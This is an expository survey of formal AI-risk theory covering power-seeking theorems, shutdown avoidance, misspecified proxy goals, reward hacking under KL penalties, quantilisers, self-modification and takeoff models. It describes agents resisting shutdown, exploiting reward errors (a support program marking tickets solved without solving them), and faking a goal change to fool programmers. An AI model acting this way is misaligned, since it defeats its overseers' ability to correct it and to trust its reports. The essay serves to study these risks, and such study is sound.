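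Turner and colleagues use "most" goals to mean most of the ways to shuffle a given set of rewards among the states, as in the table. One theorem shows that if an action leads to a copy of everything its rival leads to, and to something extra, it is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled goals as its rival, whatever the discount rate. Few environments are that symmetrical. A more widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future (γ = 1). These agents tend to end up in whichever part of the environment offers more places to settle. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so for most reward functions they avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost on the left can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way, but only one by going left. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive, although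 most of them do not resemble the game's real score.

An agent's preference for states with more options depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. At γ = 0, if the rewards are independent random numbers from the same distribution, an agent choosing between two neighbouring states is equally likely to prefer either, however many options lie beyond them. The preference also depends on whether the agent can undo a step. If it can move with certainty between two states in a single step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of those states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is close to zero for a far-sighted agent. The model treats shutdown as permanent, but a machine that could rely on its operators to switch it back on the next day with the same goal would have much less reason to resist.

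Some of the results are reassuring. An agent that keeps its options open will tend to avoid irreversible actions such as smashing a vase. The definition of power also doesn't guarantee that seeking it is optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the action that leads to less power is optimal with a probability of 2/3. This is possible because power is an average across goals, so large gains for a few goals can raise it, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many goals it is best for.

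The shutdown theorem assumes a reward function that covers every state the agent can reach, an endless horizon, at least one action that avoids shutdown, and equal weight for every way of shuffling the rewards among states. The paper's theorems also assume full knowledge of the current state and a perfectly optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality assumption and extends the result to many decision procedures that a change of parameters can redirect from one outcome to another, including any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. The equal weighting is harder to defend, because designers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

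If a designer chooses a goal that makes a machine simply prefer being off, the machine will try to get someone to press its shutdown button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that covers both this case and the opposite one, in which an agent prefers the button to stay unpressed and tries to prevent anyone from pressing it. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one preference or the other.

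Benavoli and colleagues propose that the machine's preferences should depend on what its user says, and that a shutdown instruction should take priority over any amount of success at the task. A real-valued utility function cannot give the instruction this priority, because a large enough gain at the task would outweigh it. They therefore give up continuity, one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The resulting agent would still rank its options, but it would not be an expected-utility maximiser in the usual sense.

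### Random desires

The tree and Turner's model both leave out any preference the machine has about how it reaches an outcome. Gallow thinks this matters because a machine that wants to calculate π may dislike interrupting its calculations to dismantle humanity. He asks what a superintelligent agent, Sia, would choose if her desires covered everything about a possible world, including her own actions. He draws those desires at random, giving each world the same expected value to her, with a distribution symmetrical around that value. How much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another.

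If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one. This is true however the choice is described, so she is as likely to prefer seizing the power station as leaving it alone. Gallow finds biases only in more complicated decisions.

When there are three or more acts, Sia leans towards those that leave less to chance. Her expected utility for an act A is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages of many random numbers tend to stay near the middle. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of that expected utility is proportional to

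√(Σ P(W given A)²)

where W runs over the possible worlds. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for one that amounts to a coin toss between two worlds. A wider spread makes an act more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. The effect can be modest: in Gallow's illustration, the three acts have probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. If anything, this bias counts against some of Bostrom's items, since the results of new technology or a redesigned mind are hard to predict.

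Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can choose between prizes a and b later, but will certainly choose a if she changes her desires now. Changing them leads to one particular world, while keeping them lets her choose whichever she prefers of two others. If the values she assigns to all three worlds come from the same distribution, there is a 2/3 probability that the best one is among the two she can reach by keeping her desires.

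The remaining bias is towards having more choices later, and it works like the tree. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of many others, she will probably wait. But this isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that she can either walk away safely, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with pulling the trigger than with walking away, so a Sia with random desires will probably pull it.

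Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology, cognitive improvement or survival, and concludes that the three biases he does find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly. His result applies to an agent whose desires can concern anything, including its own conduct, and does not assume an endless future. Whoever describes the decision has to specify the available actions and their consequences, because Gallow knows of no natural way to draw decisions at random.

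Gallow's distribution over desires, which he adopts for the sake of argument, is a weak point. A machine that wants paperclips doesn't assign unrelated values to a world with a thousand of them and a world with a thousand and one. If it likes paperclips in one world, it likes them in others, and steel helps it make them in nearly all of those worlds. Desires with this pattern are a tiny fraction of all possible desires, but they are the kind people write down and probably the kind they train. Gallow remarks that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. His result shows that ignorance about a machine's goals is a poor basis for predicting catastrophe, but it leaves open whether the goals we are likely to give machines are harmless.

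### When one position is more powerful than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a middle position. His agents move through finite decision trees and have random utilities for final outcomes only. He assumes that all ways of shuffling the utilities among outcomes are equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the utilities to be independent of one another.

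Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. If one branch offers everything another offers and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to take it. If the branch extends the agent's range in every direction, so that the agent can do slightly better whatever its goal, the agent is practically certain to take it, even at a small enough risk of a bad outcome. Survival usually fits this description, because a living agent can do nothing and get whatever would have happened had it died. Money, energy and computing power also fit, to the extent that they help with every goal. Free information at least never narrows an agent's range, since the agent can always ignore what it learns.

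Real choices are rarely this simple, because most actions close off some options. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In position Y, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 from X and 5/6 from Y. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from X and 1/2 from Y. The position that gives a random agent more power therefore depends on how such agents get their goals.

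The uncertainty shrinks when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every maximiser would value such power highly, unless it was already doing very well or would lose too much in the attempt. The theorems predict much less when many agents compete, even the strongest can't dominate, and a bid for power carries heavy risks. The alarming prediction therefore applies mainly to an agent already close to being able to take over.

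Tarsney's result doesn't assume an infinite time horizon, but it does assume that one of the agent's options gives it more power and that the agent cares only about outcomes. If the agent might have a strong aversion to seizing power, Tarsney can no longer conclude that it is practically certain to choose that option. Gaining power also doesn't always take it from someone else. In his example, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that each could have any topping by asking. When agents want different things and won't defer, power depends at least partly on which agents can stop which others.

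### Goals that leave something out

A machine can also do great damage without seeking power if its goal omits something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that people care about and limited resources for providing them. They give an AI system a proxy goal that includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a service that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers can measure revenue fairly easily and engagement with some effort, so they tell the system to raise those two.

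Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being start at 6 each, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. The system first uses spare attention, which raises revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each and the total to about 19.5. After that, it can only gain by taking attention from diversity and well-being. If it continues to the end, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total drops to about 14.1, below where it started. Anyone watching the proxy would have seen steady progress for most of this time.

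With a floor at zero, the loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be as large as you like under these conditions:

- The goal is fixed and omits at least one attribute that people care about.
- More of every attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the attributes eventually compete.
- Changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
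- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh any gains elsewhere.
- The system continues until its proxy score approaches the highest possible level.

The proof starts with any level of true utility, however low, and the set of states that people would rate at least that highly. From the state in this set with the highest proxy score, the system can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it must lie outside the set. A system that maximises its proxy therefore ends up with true utility below the chosen level, whichever algorithm it uses.

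This theorem requires no distribution over goals and covers every proxy of this form, including one chosen by a careful designer. But it assumes that the system has an enormous range of action and can approach the highest proxy score possible in any state of the world. A recommender that can only change the order of a list may be unable to drive well-being down without limit.

The same model suggests two remedies. If the system holds every omitted attribute constant, gains on the proxy are real gains, though somebody has to know what those attributes are to protect them. Alternatively, people can keep updating the goal by telling the system to improve whatever they currently care about most, letting it run briefly, then looking at the results and choosing again. In the model, this guarantees improvement until the things they care about most matter equally, provided that the system wastes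 nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. The system must also let them change its goal. A recommender system cannot prevent this, but Omohundro and Bostrom expect a capable maximiser to try to.

### Goals that weigh things wrongly

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show that listing everything people value isn't always enough to make a goal safe. They call a goal catastrophic if pursuing it with ever more optimising power is guaranteed to push human value to its lowest possible level. A weaker definition replaces the lowest level with a chosen threshold. They then ask whether a catastrophic goal could pass various tests of alignment.

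In their simplest world there are finitely many states, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the test limits how many of them the agent may value differently from people. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings in which one train makes a needless turn, and 0 to both trains turning, which causes a crash. The agent gives the same values as people to three of the four settings, but it gives the crash a value of 1 and so will choose it.

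When people regard no state as perfect, an agent that misvalues a single state can cause catastrophe, however many states there are. Twenty switches have more than a million settings (2^20), and a test that allows even one error among them could pass an agent whose goal is a crash. If people regard some states as perfect, catastrophe generally requires the agent to misvalue all of those and at least one other. Testing is less reliable still in a world that varies continuously, because a catastrophic goal can pass any test, however strict, by matching human values almost everywhere except for a narrow spike in value at the worst state.

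The paper's third kind of world resembles that of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, except that the agent's goal includes every attribute people care about and rises with each of them, so only the exchange rates between attributes may be wrong. A state is efficient if nothing can improve without something else getting worse. A goal guaranteed to push human value down to a given threshold exists exactly when the set of possible states is bounded and people would rate some efficient state at or below that threshold.

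Suppose an agent runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget. Its goals are to serve many meals and to satisfy customers, and it has accurate data on both. Cheaper ingredients let it serve more meals but leave customers less satisfied. If the agent trades meals against satisfaction at the wrong rate, it may serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The owner's loss depends on the size of the mistake and the shape of the trade-off. Suppose the squares of satisfaction and meals can't add up to more than 100. The owner values twice the satisfaction plus the meals, while the agent values satisfaction plus twice the meals. The owner gets about 22.4 from their own best point and about 17.9 from the agent's, so a considerable error loses a fifth of the value. If the agent serves the maximum number of meals with no satisfaction, the owner gets 10. No efficient point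 is worse than that for the owner, so no proxy of this kind is guaranteed to push the owner below 10 here.

Cross and colleagues prove that dangerous goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They acknowledge this and describe the spiked goal as "not particularly natural". Their theorems assume nothing about how goals arise, so they can't be used to estimate how likely such goals are. The theorems do assume that optimising power grows without limit and that the agent can bring about the state it ranks highest. A long horizon isn't required, since the railway agent needs to set the switches only once.

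Thorstad doubts that training would produce large enough errors. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds. This is decent evidence that a language model can recognise what an instruction leaves unsaid, but weaker evidence of how a system would act, since answering a question about mass murder is a different task from planning a research programme.

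### What applies to a narrow system

A chess program's goal of winning is in one sense unlimited. Even if its utilities are only 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, it will always prefer a 99.99 per cent chance of winning to a 99.9 per cent chance. More computing power would nearly always help it, but it never tries to get any because all it can do is move pieces.

On the board, the chess program behaves much as the theorems suggest. It normally protects its queen because a player with a queen can reach more positions, and it protects its king for the same reason that Pac-Man avoids ghosts. Off the board, almost none of the theorems' assumptions hold. The program's goal covers the result of the game, and being unplugged is not a possible result. Its planning horizon ends with the game, it has no move that stops anyone from unplugging it, and its engineers chose its goal instead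 of drawing it at random. The most important protection is its lack of actions outside the game. If somebody gave the same program a bank account and a way to rent servers, it would have a reason to spend money on servers to win at chess.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the systems he worries about by three properties, none of which requires utility maximisation. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model represents reasonably accurately what they would gain from power over people. A chess program plans but lacks the other two properties, however strictly it maximises, while a general agent might have all three without maximising anything consistently.

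The results about badly specified goals apply to narrow systems more readily than the power-seeking results do. A recommender can do harm without acquiring anything, because choosing what people see already shifts their attention from things the goal omits to things the goal includes. The railway agent has four possible settings, and one of them kills people. Neither system can take actions that would cause the unlimited losses in the theorems, but the harm it can do may still be serious.

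The restaurant agent is harder to classify. Its task is narrow, but it spends money, which is useful for almost anything. "Runs a restaurant" could describe an agent with a fixed weekly budget and a list of approved suppliers, whose opportunities to seek power are negligible. It could also describe one that may borrow, hire staff, negotiate leases and plan years ahead. Expanding the business would then serve either of its goals, and rivals or a cautious owner would be in its way.

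All these systems also stop optimising at some point, unlike those in the theorems about badly specified goals. In the recommender example, the total rose before it fell, so a system that had stopped early would have left people better off. This is the appeal of designs such as quantilisers, which pick at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best.

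## What limits on computation do to a maximiser

No real system has unlimited time to compute, but most of the agents in the theorems about power-seeking and badly specified goals do. A bounded maximiser either has a limited amount of computation or loses utility by using it. In the standard model this makes it safer, but only while the utility it loses by deliberating stays large compared with what it can gain from deliberating. Designers can also limit a system on purpose, and some of these limits work better than others. If an agent can modify itself, though, imperfect reasoning creates a danger that a perfect maximiser doesn't face.

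### The price of leaving the default policy

The model starts from a default policy, p0, which is the set of probabilities with which the agent would choose each action before deliberating. Deliberation changes these to new probabilities, p, and the agent pays for the change. The price depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from p0:

D(p, p0) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / p0(a))

The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely each action has become, averaged over the actions using the new probabilities. It is zero if the probabilities don't change. If the agent becomes certain to take an action that had a default probability of 0.9, the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1. If the action had a default probability of 0.001, the divergence is ln(1,000), or about 6.9.

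Leibfried and Braun (2016), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*, have the agent choose p to maximise

(1 − β) × Σ p(a)U(a) − β × D(p, p0)

where β lies between 0 and 1 and is high when deliberation is expensive. To solve this, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another. At the best p, no such move can help, so (1 − β)U(a) − β ln(p(a)/p0(a)) must be the same for every action. Dividing by β and rearranging shows that ln(p(a)/p0(a)) equals λU(a) plus a constant, where λ = (1 − β)/β. Therefore

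p(a) = p0(a) × exp(λU(a)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is close to 1, λ is close to 0 and the agent follows its default policy. As β approaches 0, λ grows without limit and the agent becomes a full maximiser.

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed a related model in economics. It assumes that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, and Sims found that this limit works much like a cost of adjustment. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived the logarithm from three requirements: the cost of a change must depend only on probabilities, the costs of successive steps must add up, and reaching a less likely state must cost more.

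Ortega and Braun also explain what λ could mean in practice. It plays much the same role as the number of draws when you draw numbered balls from an urn, putting each one back, and keep a note of the highest number so far. Each draw raises the expected highest number, but by less than the one before, so if every draw carries a penalty, it eventually makes sense to stop. In their illustration, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, that point comes after about 35 draws.

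An agent that first worked out the ideal amount of thinking would face a harder problem than one that simply optimised. Ortega and Braun's agent avoids this old puzzle because it searches at random until its resources run out, without calculating how long to think. The formula is an observer's description of the result.

The model's main weakness is that it measures computational resources in units of information, not in time or memory. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) leaves the connection between these measures to future work. This matters for safety because a harmful action that would take months to discover by search may take a moment to find if somebody has described it on a website.

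### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a company's support program has three possible actions. It can send a standard reply, which solves one customer's problem, or investigate a fault, which solves two. It can also mark ten open tickets as solved without solving any of them. Its utility function counts the tickets marked as solved, so the three actions have utilities of 1, 2 and 10. Their default probabilities are 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001.

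| λ | Reply | Investigate | Mark ten tickets | Average marked as solved | Average really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 88.9% | 10.8% | 0.2% | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 78.0% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 1.84 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 87.4% | 8.89 | 0.16 |

A little deliberation helps customers slightly, because the program investigates more often. With more deliberation, the program mostly exploits the error in its utility function. The exploit becomes the most likely action when λ reaches about 0.76, because the standard reply starts out 900 times as likely as the exploit and exp(0.76 × 9) is roughly 900.

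Lowering the exploit's default probability gives only limited protection. If that probability were a thousand times lower, at one in a million, the exploit would still become the most likely action once λ reached about 1.5. The protection grows only with the logarithm of the action's rarity, while the exploit's attraction grows in proportion to λ and to the size of the error. An action with a default probability of exactly zero stays at zero however high λ goes, so a short list of actions protects a narrow system from the actions it leaves out, even when computation is plentiful.

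Doubling every utility has the same effect on a bounded maximiser as doubling λ, whereas the scale of the utilities makes no difference to an ordinary maximiser. A bounded program can therefore become more dangerous when the stakes rise, even if its computer is no faster.

Naudé includes this model in his account of AI decision-making, but he expects AI agents to face fewer computational limits than people and thinks they may learn with less effort. If so, λ will tend to rise, and the difficulty of deliberation will provide less safety as the technology improves.

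The effects of deliberation can also accumulate. If the program adopts its new probabilities as its next default policy, the next round multiplies them by exp(λU) again. Ten rounds at λ = 0.1, each using little computation, give the same result as one round at λ = 1, so the exploit's probability rises from 0.1 to 87 per cent though no single round looks alarming. A program can therefore have a tight limit on computation when it acts and still follow a default policy that took a lot of optimisation to produce. ACAS X is an extreme example because it acts from a precomputed table.

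### The same formula in language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model by having people compare pairs of its answers. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to score higher. To keep it from changing too much, they subtract a penalty, which is some weight c times the KL divergence from the original model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the policy that maximises the total:

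new probability = original probability × exp(reward/c) / Z

This is the bounded maximiser again, with the original model as the default policy and λ = 1/c. (Papers on fine-tuning usually call the weight β, but it isn't quite the β used above.) In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret the formula as a form of Bayes' rule, with the original model supplying the prior probabilities and the reward supplying the evidence. They point out that without the penalty, maximising the reward makes the model collapse onto a narrow set of outputs.

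Developers choose c and can keep it high even when computation takes few resources, whereas in the support program physical limits determine how many resources computation takes. The formula also describes the best possible result of training, which real training may not reach.

Even when training does reach it, the penalty doesn't favour a good answer over a bad one if the original model was equally likely to give either. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, notes that the answers' relative probability then depends only on the reward. If the worse of two such images mistakenly scores 2 points higher and c is 1, it becomes about seven times as likely as the better one.

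Some developers periodically reset the penalty so that it measures distance from the latest version of the model instead of the original. By the same arithmetic as for the ten rounds of deliberation, k resets should lead to the same optimum as dividing c by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that the two methods gave roughly the same reward-model score, but that the true reward was significantly higher with resets, which the formula can't explain. The paper suggests that the path training takes may be responsible. The formula is therefore a useful guide to the pressure on a model, but it doesn't fully describe the effects of training.

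### When the penalty fails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the penalty can compensate for a faulty reward. They treat the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The result depends on how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

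Suppose the original model's reward has a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. It then exceeds 1,000 about once in a billion answers. If training raises this to one in a hundred, the average reward goes up by at least 10, and the divergence is only about 0.15. If training instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers, the average also rises by at least 10, but the divergence is about 0.0003. With a light tail of e^(−t), reaching either of these frequencies gives a divergence of about 10.

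Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an average reward as high as you like while diverging as little as you like from the original model. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the true value of the policy's answers may be no higher than that of the original model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the formula, Z is infinite for every positive λ, so no policy is optimal even with the penalty.

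The outcome is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. If only middling answers are misjudged, some of them by a lot, the very highest scores go mostly to middling answers, even if the errors are light-tailed and average out to zero.

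Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of sequences of random or generated text and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, which is fairly reassuring. They also searched for text that would get an extreme reward. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of 13.35. But they could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and other researchers had already found that optimising too hard against small reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the models' errors depend on true value.

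Developers could cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. This is harmless if the extreme values are errors, but not if they reflect real outcomes. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with capped rewards would treat a ruinous loss as no worse than a loss at the cap.

A penalty other than KL may work better. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on rewards they had made heavy-tailed by raising the scores to powers of up to 10, which preserves their order but exaggerates the extremes. They used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. With the KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, while the stand-in score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi divergences, a family of measures that penalise large increases in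 probability more severely, the stand-in score generally rose and then levelled off. Because Zhang and colleagues created the heavy tails themselves, the experiment shows what would happen if such errors occurred but doesn't measure how common they are.

### Satisficers and quantilisers

A limit on the Rényi divergence of infinite order caps the factor by which any action's probability can grow, because this divergence depends only on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor. A limit on the KL divergence does not cap this factor directly. In the support program at λ = 1, the exploit is 874 times as likely as it was by default. Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers, are also based on capping this factor.

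Satisficers are an older idea, from the economist Herbert Simon, who suggested in the 1950s that people look for an option that is good enough and then stop. Some AI researchers have proposed building machines that do the same. If the support program accepts any utility of at least 2, it can either investigate or use the exploit of marking ten tickets. A program that gives the two actions equal chances will choose the exploit half the time, and one that always takes the highest utility still counts as a satisficer. If the company raises the standard to 3, only the exploit is good enough. A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the work because that seems the easiest acceptable plan.

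Kwa and colleagues analysed a satisficer that chooses at random, in proportion to its default probabilities, among actions that score above a threshold. When the errors in the scores are independent of true value and heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the default policy. A satisficer with a high enough threshold therefore has much the same problem as a maximiser.

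A quantiliser ranks its actions by utility, keeps the top-ranked actions whose default probabilities add up to q, and chooses among them in proportion to those probabilities. With q = 0.1, the support program's options are investigating (default probability 0.099) and marking tickets (0.001). It investigates 99 per cent of the time and solves an average of 1.98 real problems, more than in any row of the table above.

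No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was by default. So the expected harm from a single decision is at most 1/q times that of the default policy, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. A bounded maximiser gives no such guarantee, but the common practice of generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward does, because no answer becomes more than n times as likely.

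The guarantee depends on how safe the default policy is. If imitating people would cause a disaster once in a thousand decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 might cause one in a hundred. That risk may be tolerable for a single decision, but over 100 independent decisions the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent under the default.

Quantilising also makes a system less capable. A quantiliser will hardly ever choose a brilliant plan that people would come up with once in a billion attempts unless q is tiny, and with a tiny q the guarantee means little. The support program exploits the error 10 per cent of the time with q = 0.01 and every time with q = 0.001. Since a smaller q earns more whenever the utility function is accurate, a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to reduce it.

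### Bounded agents that modify themselves

All these limits assume that the agent does not change its own design. Omohundro expected a capable maximiser to protect its goal, and Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that being able to modify itself does not harm a perfect maximiser that judges future changes by its present utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that this ability can harm an imperfect agent.

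In this model, the agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts later steps by a factor γ, so it can expect at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. At every step it chooses both an action and the policy it will use next. The model includes four imperfections, each limited in size. The agent may choose slightly worse actions than the best available, or have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too low a discount factor.

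Only errors in choosing can compound. If the agent's initial policy is within ε of the best expected utility, its expected loss as measured at step t can be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1)

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss can grow from 0.01 to about 0.1 by step 23, and by step 67 it can reach 10, which is everything. This happens because the agent discounts distant steps so heavily. From where it stands at the start, ruining itself at step 67 costs less than 0.01, so a modification with that effect falls within its margin of error.

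The other errors can also do damage, but the damage doesn't grow with time. An error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and an error of 0.01 in beliefs causes a loss of at most about 1.65. An agent that optimises perfectly has no reason to make itself worse by its own standards, even when those standards are slightly wrong.

A wrong utility function can still be a serious problem. The limit of 0.2 applies only if the function is nearly right in every situation, so it doesn't cover goals that omit something important. An agent with a seriously wrong goal and perfect reasoning would keep that goal, which could be worse than drifting.

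These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate this way. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any time and that no human corrects it. They also use a simple limit on the size of errors, leaving the information-cost model to future work. An agent that cares only about discounted utility loses no more than ε, measured from its starting point. The deterioration is a problem when designers care about the distant future but gave the agent a discount factor to make planning easier. A collision-avoidance system that can't alter its own software can't deteriorate this way.

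### When changing goals serves the old goal

Even a maximiser that reasons perfectly might change its utility function if it isn't the most powerful agent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, set aside agents that value the change itself and say that a maximiser should make the change exactly when it expects to be better off by its current utility function. This usually requires that the agent cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function.

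They imagine a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to look after the programmers, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. If it visibly rewrites its utility function to care about them as well as paperclips, they may let it run, and it will then make more paperclips than if they had switched it off. Similarly, an agent that has made itself hate giving in to threats and blackmail is a poor target for them.

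A series of such bargains can leave an agent working against its original goal. Suppose the paperclip maximiser allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, and both agree to value the two products equally. They then meet a stronger agent that wants more thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. Both choices were rational, but the paperclip maximiser now wants to eliminate paperclips. It could have protected itself by insisting that any later change also satisfy its original goal, but an ally would have less reason to trust an agent that kept this condition.

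These bargains offer people only limited reassurance. The programmers have influence while they can switch the machine off and inspect its goals, and the machine would do even better if it could fool them by faking the change. An agent that rapidly became dominant would probably keep its original utility function, since it would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Miller and colleagues think that fierce competition among many equally advanced agents might instead force all the agents towards nearly the same utility function, one suited to survival.

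Limits on human rationality also affect whether a machine stays under supervision. Benavoli and colleagues study a machine whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences and which can act, do nothing or leave the decision to the person. If the person is perfectly rational, the machine always stays under supervision. If the person is only boundedly rational, it reliably does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. The usual way of collecting preferences for fine-tuning makes this harder, because it forces people to pick one of two answers even when they can't compare them. They may then choose differently on different days, and a machine with too little uncertainty about their preferences could treat the inconsistency as a reason to overrule them.

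## Models of rapid self-improvement

Most people who expect a fast takeoff imagine a machine that makes itself more intelligent and so gets better at making further improvements, although a bounded agent that rewrites itself can also make itself worse. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a fast takeoff in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

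Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument implicitly assumes repetition, in which one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. But a series of improvements can continue for ever and still produce only a small total gain. If the first step is a gain of 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent, and each later gain half the one before, the total never reaches 22 per cent. An explosion requires the steps to stay large enough and quick enough, and Good gave no reason to expect either.

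### Effort and resistance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the problem as a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted effort that people and the machine put into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to increase the machine's intelligence by one more unit.

Suppose the machine's own effort is proportional to its intelligence. If resistance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considered a case in which resistance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. Intelligence then grows hyperbolically, reaching infinity in a finite time.

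In Bostrom's example of rapid self-improvement, the designers alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), once the machine contributes too, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit a machine whose effort starts equal to its designers' and grows with its intelligence.

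Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. In his example, the machine needs nearly the whole 18 months to reach 100 times its initial intelligence, and all further growth happens in about the last eight days. This takeoff could be fast or moderate, depending on where human-level intelligence lies on the curve, and Bostrom gave no unit for measuring intelligence.

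### The limits of a perfect predictor

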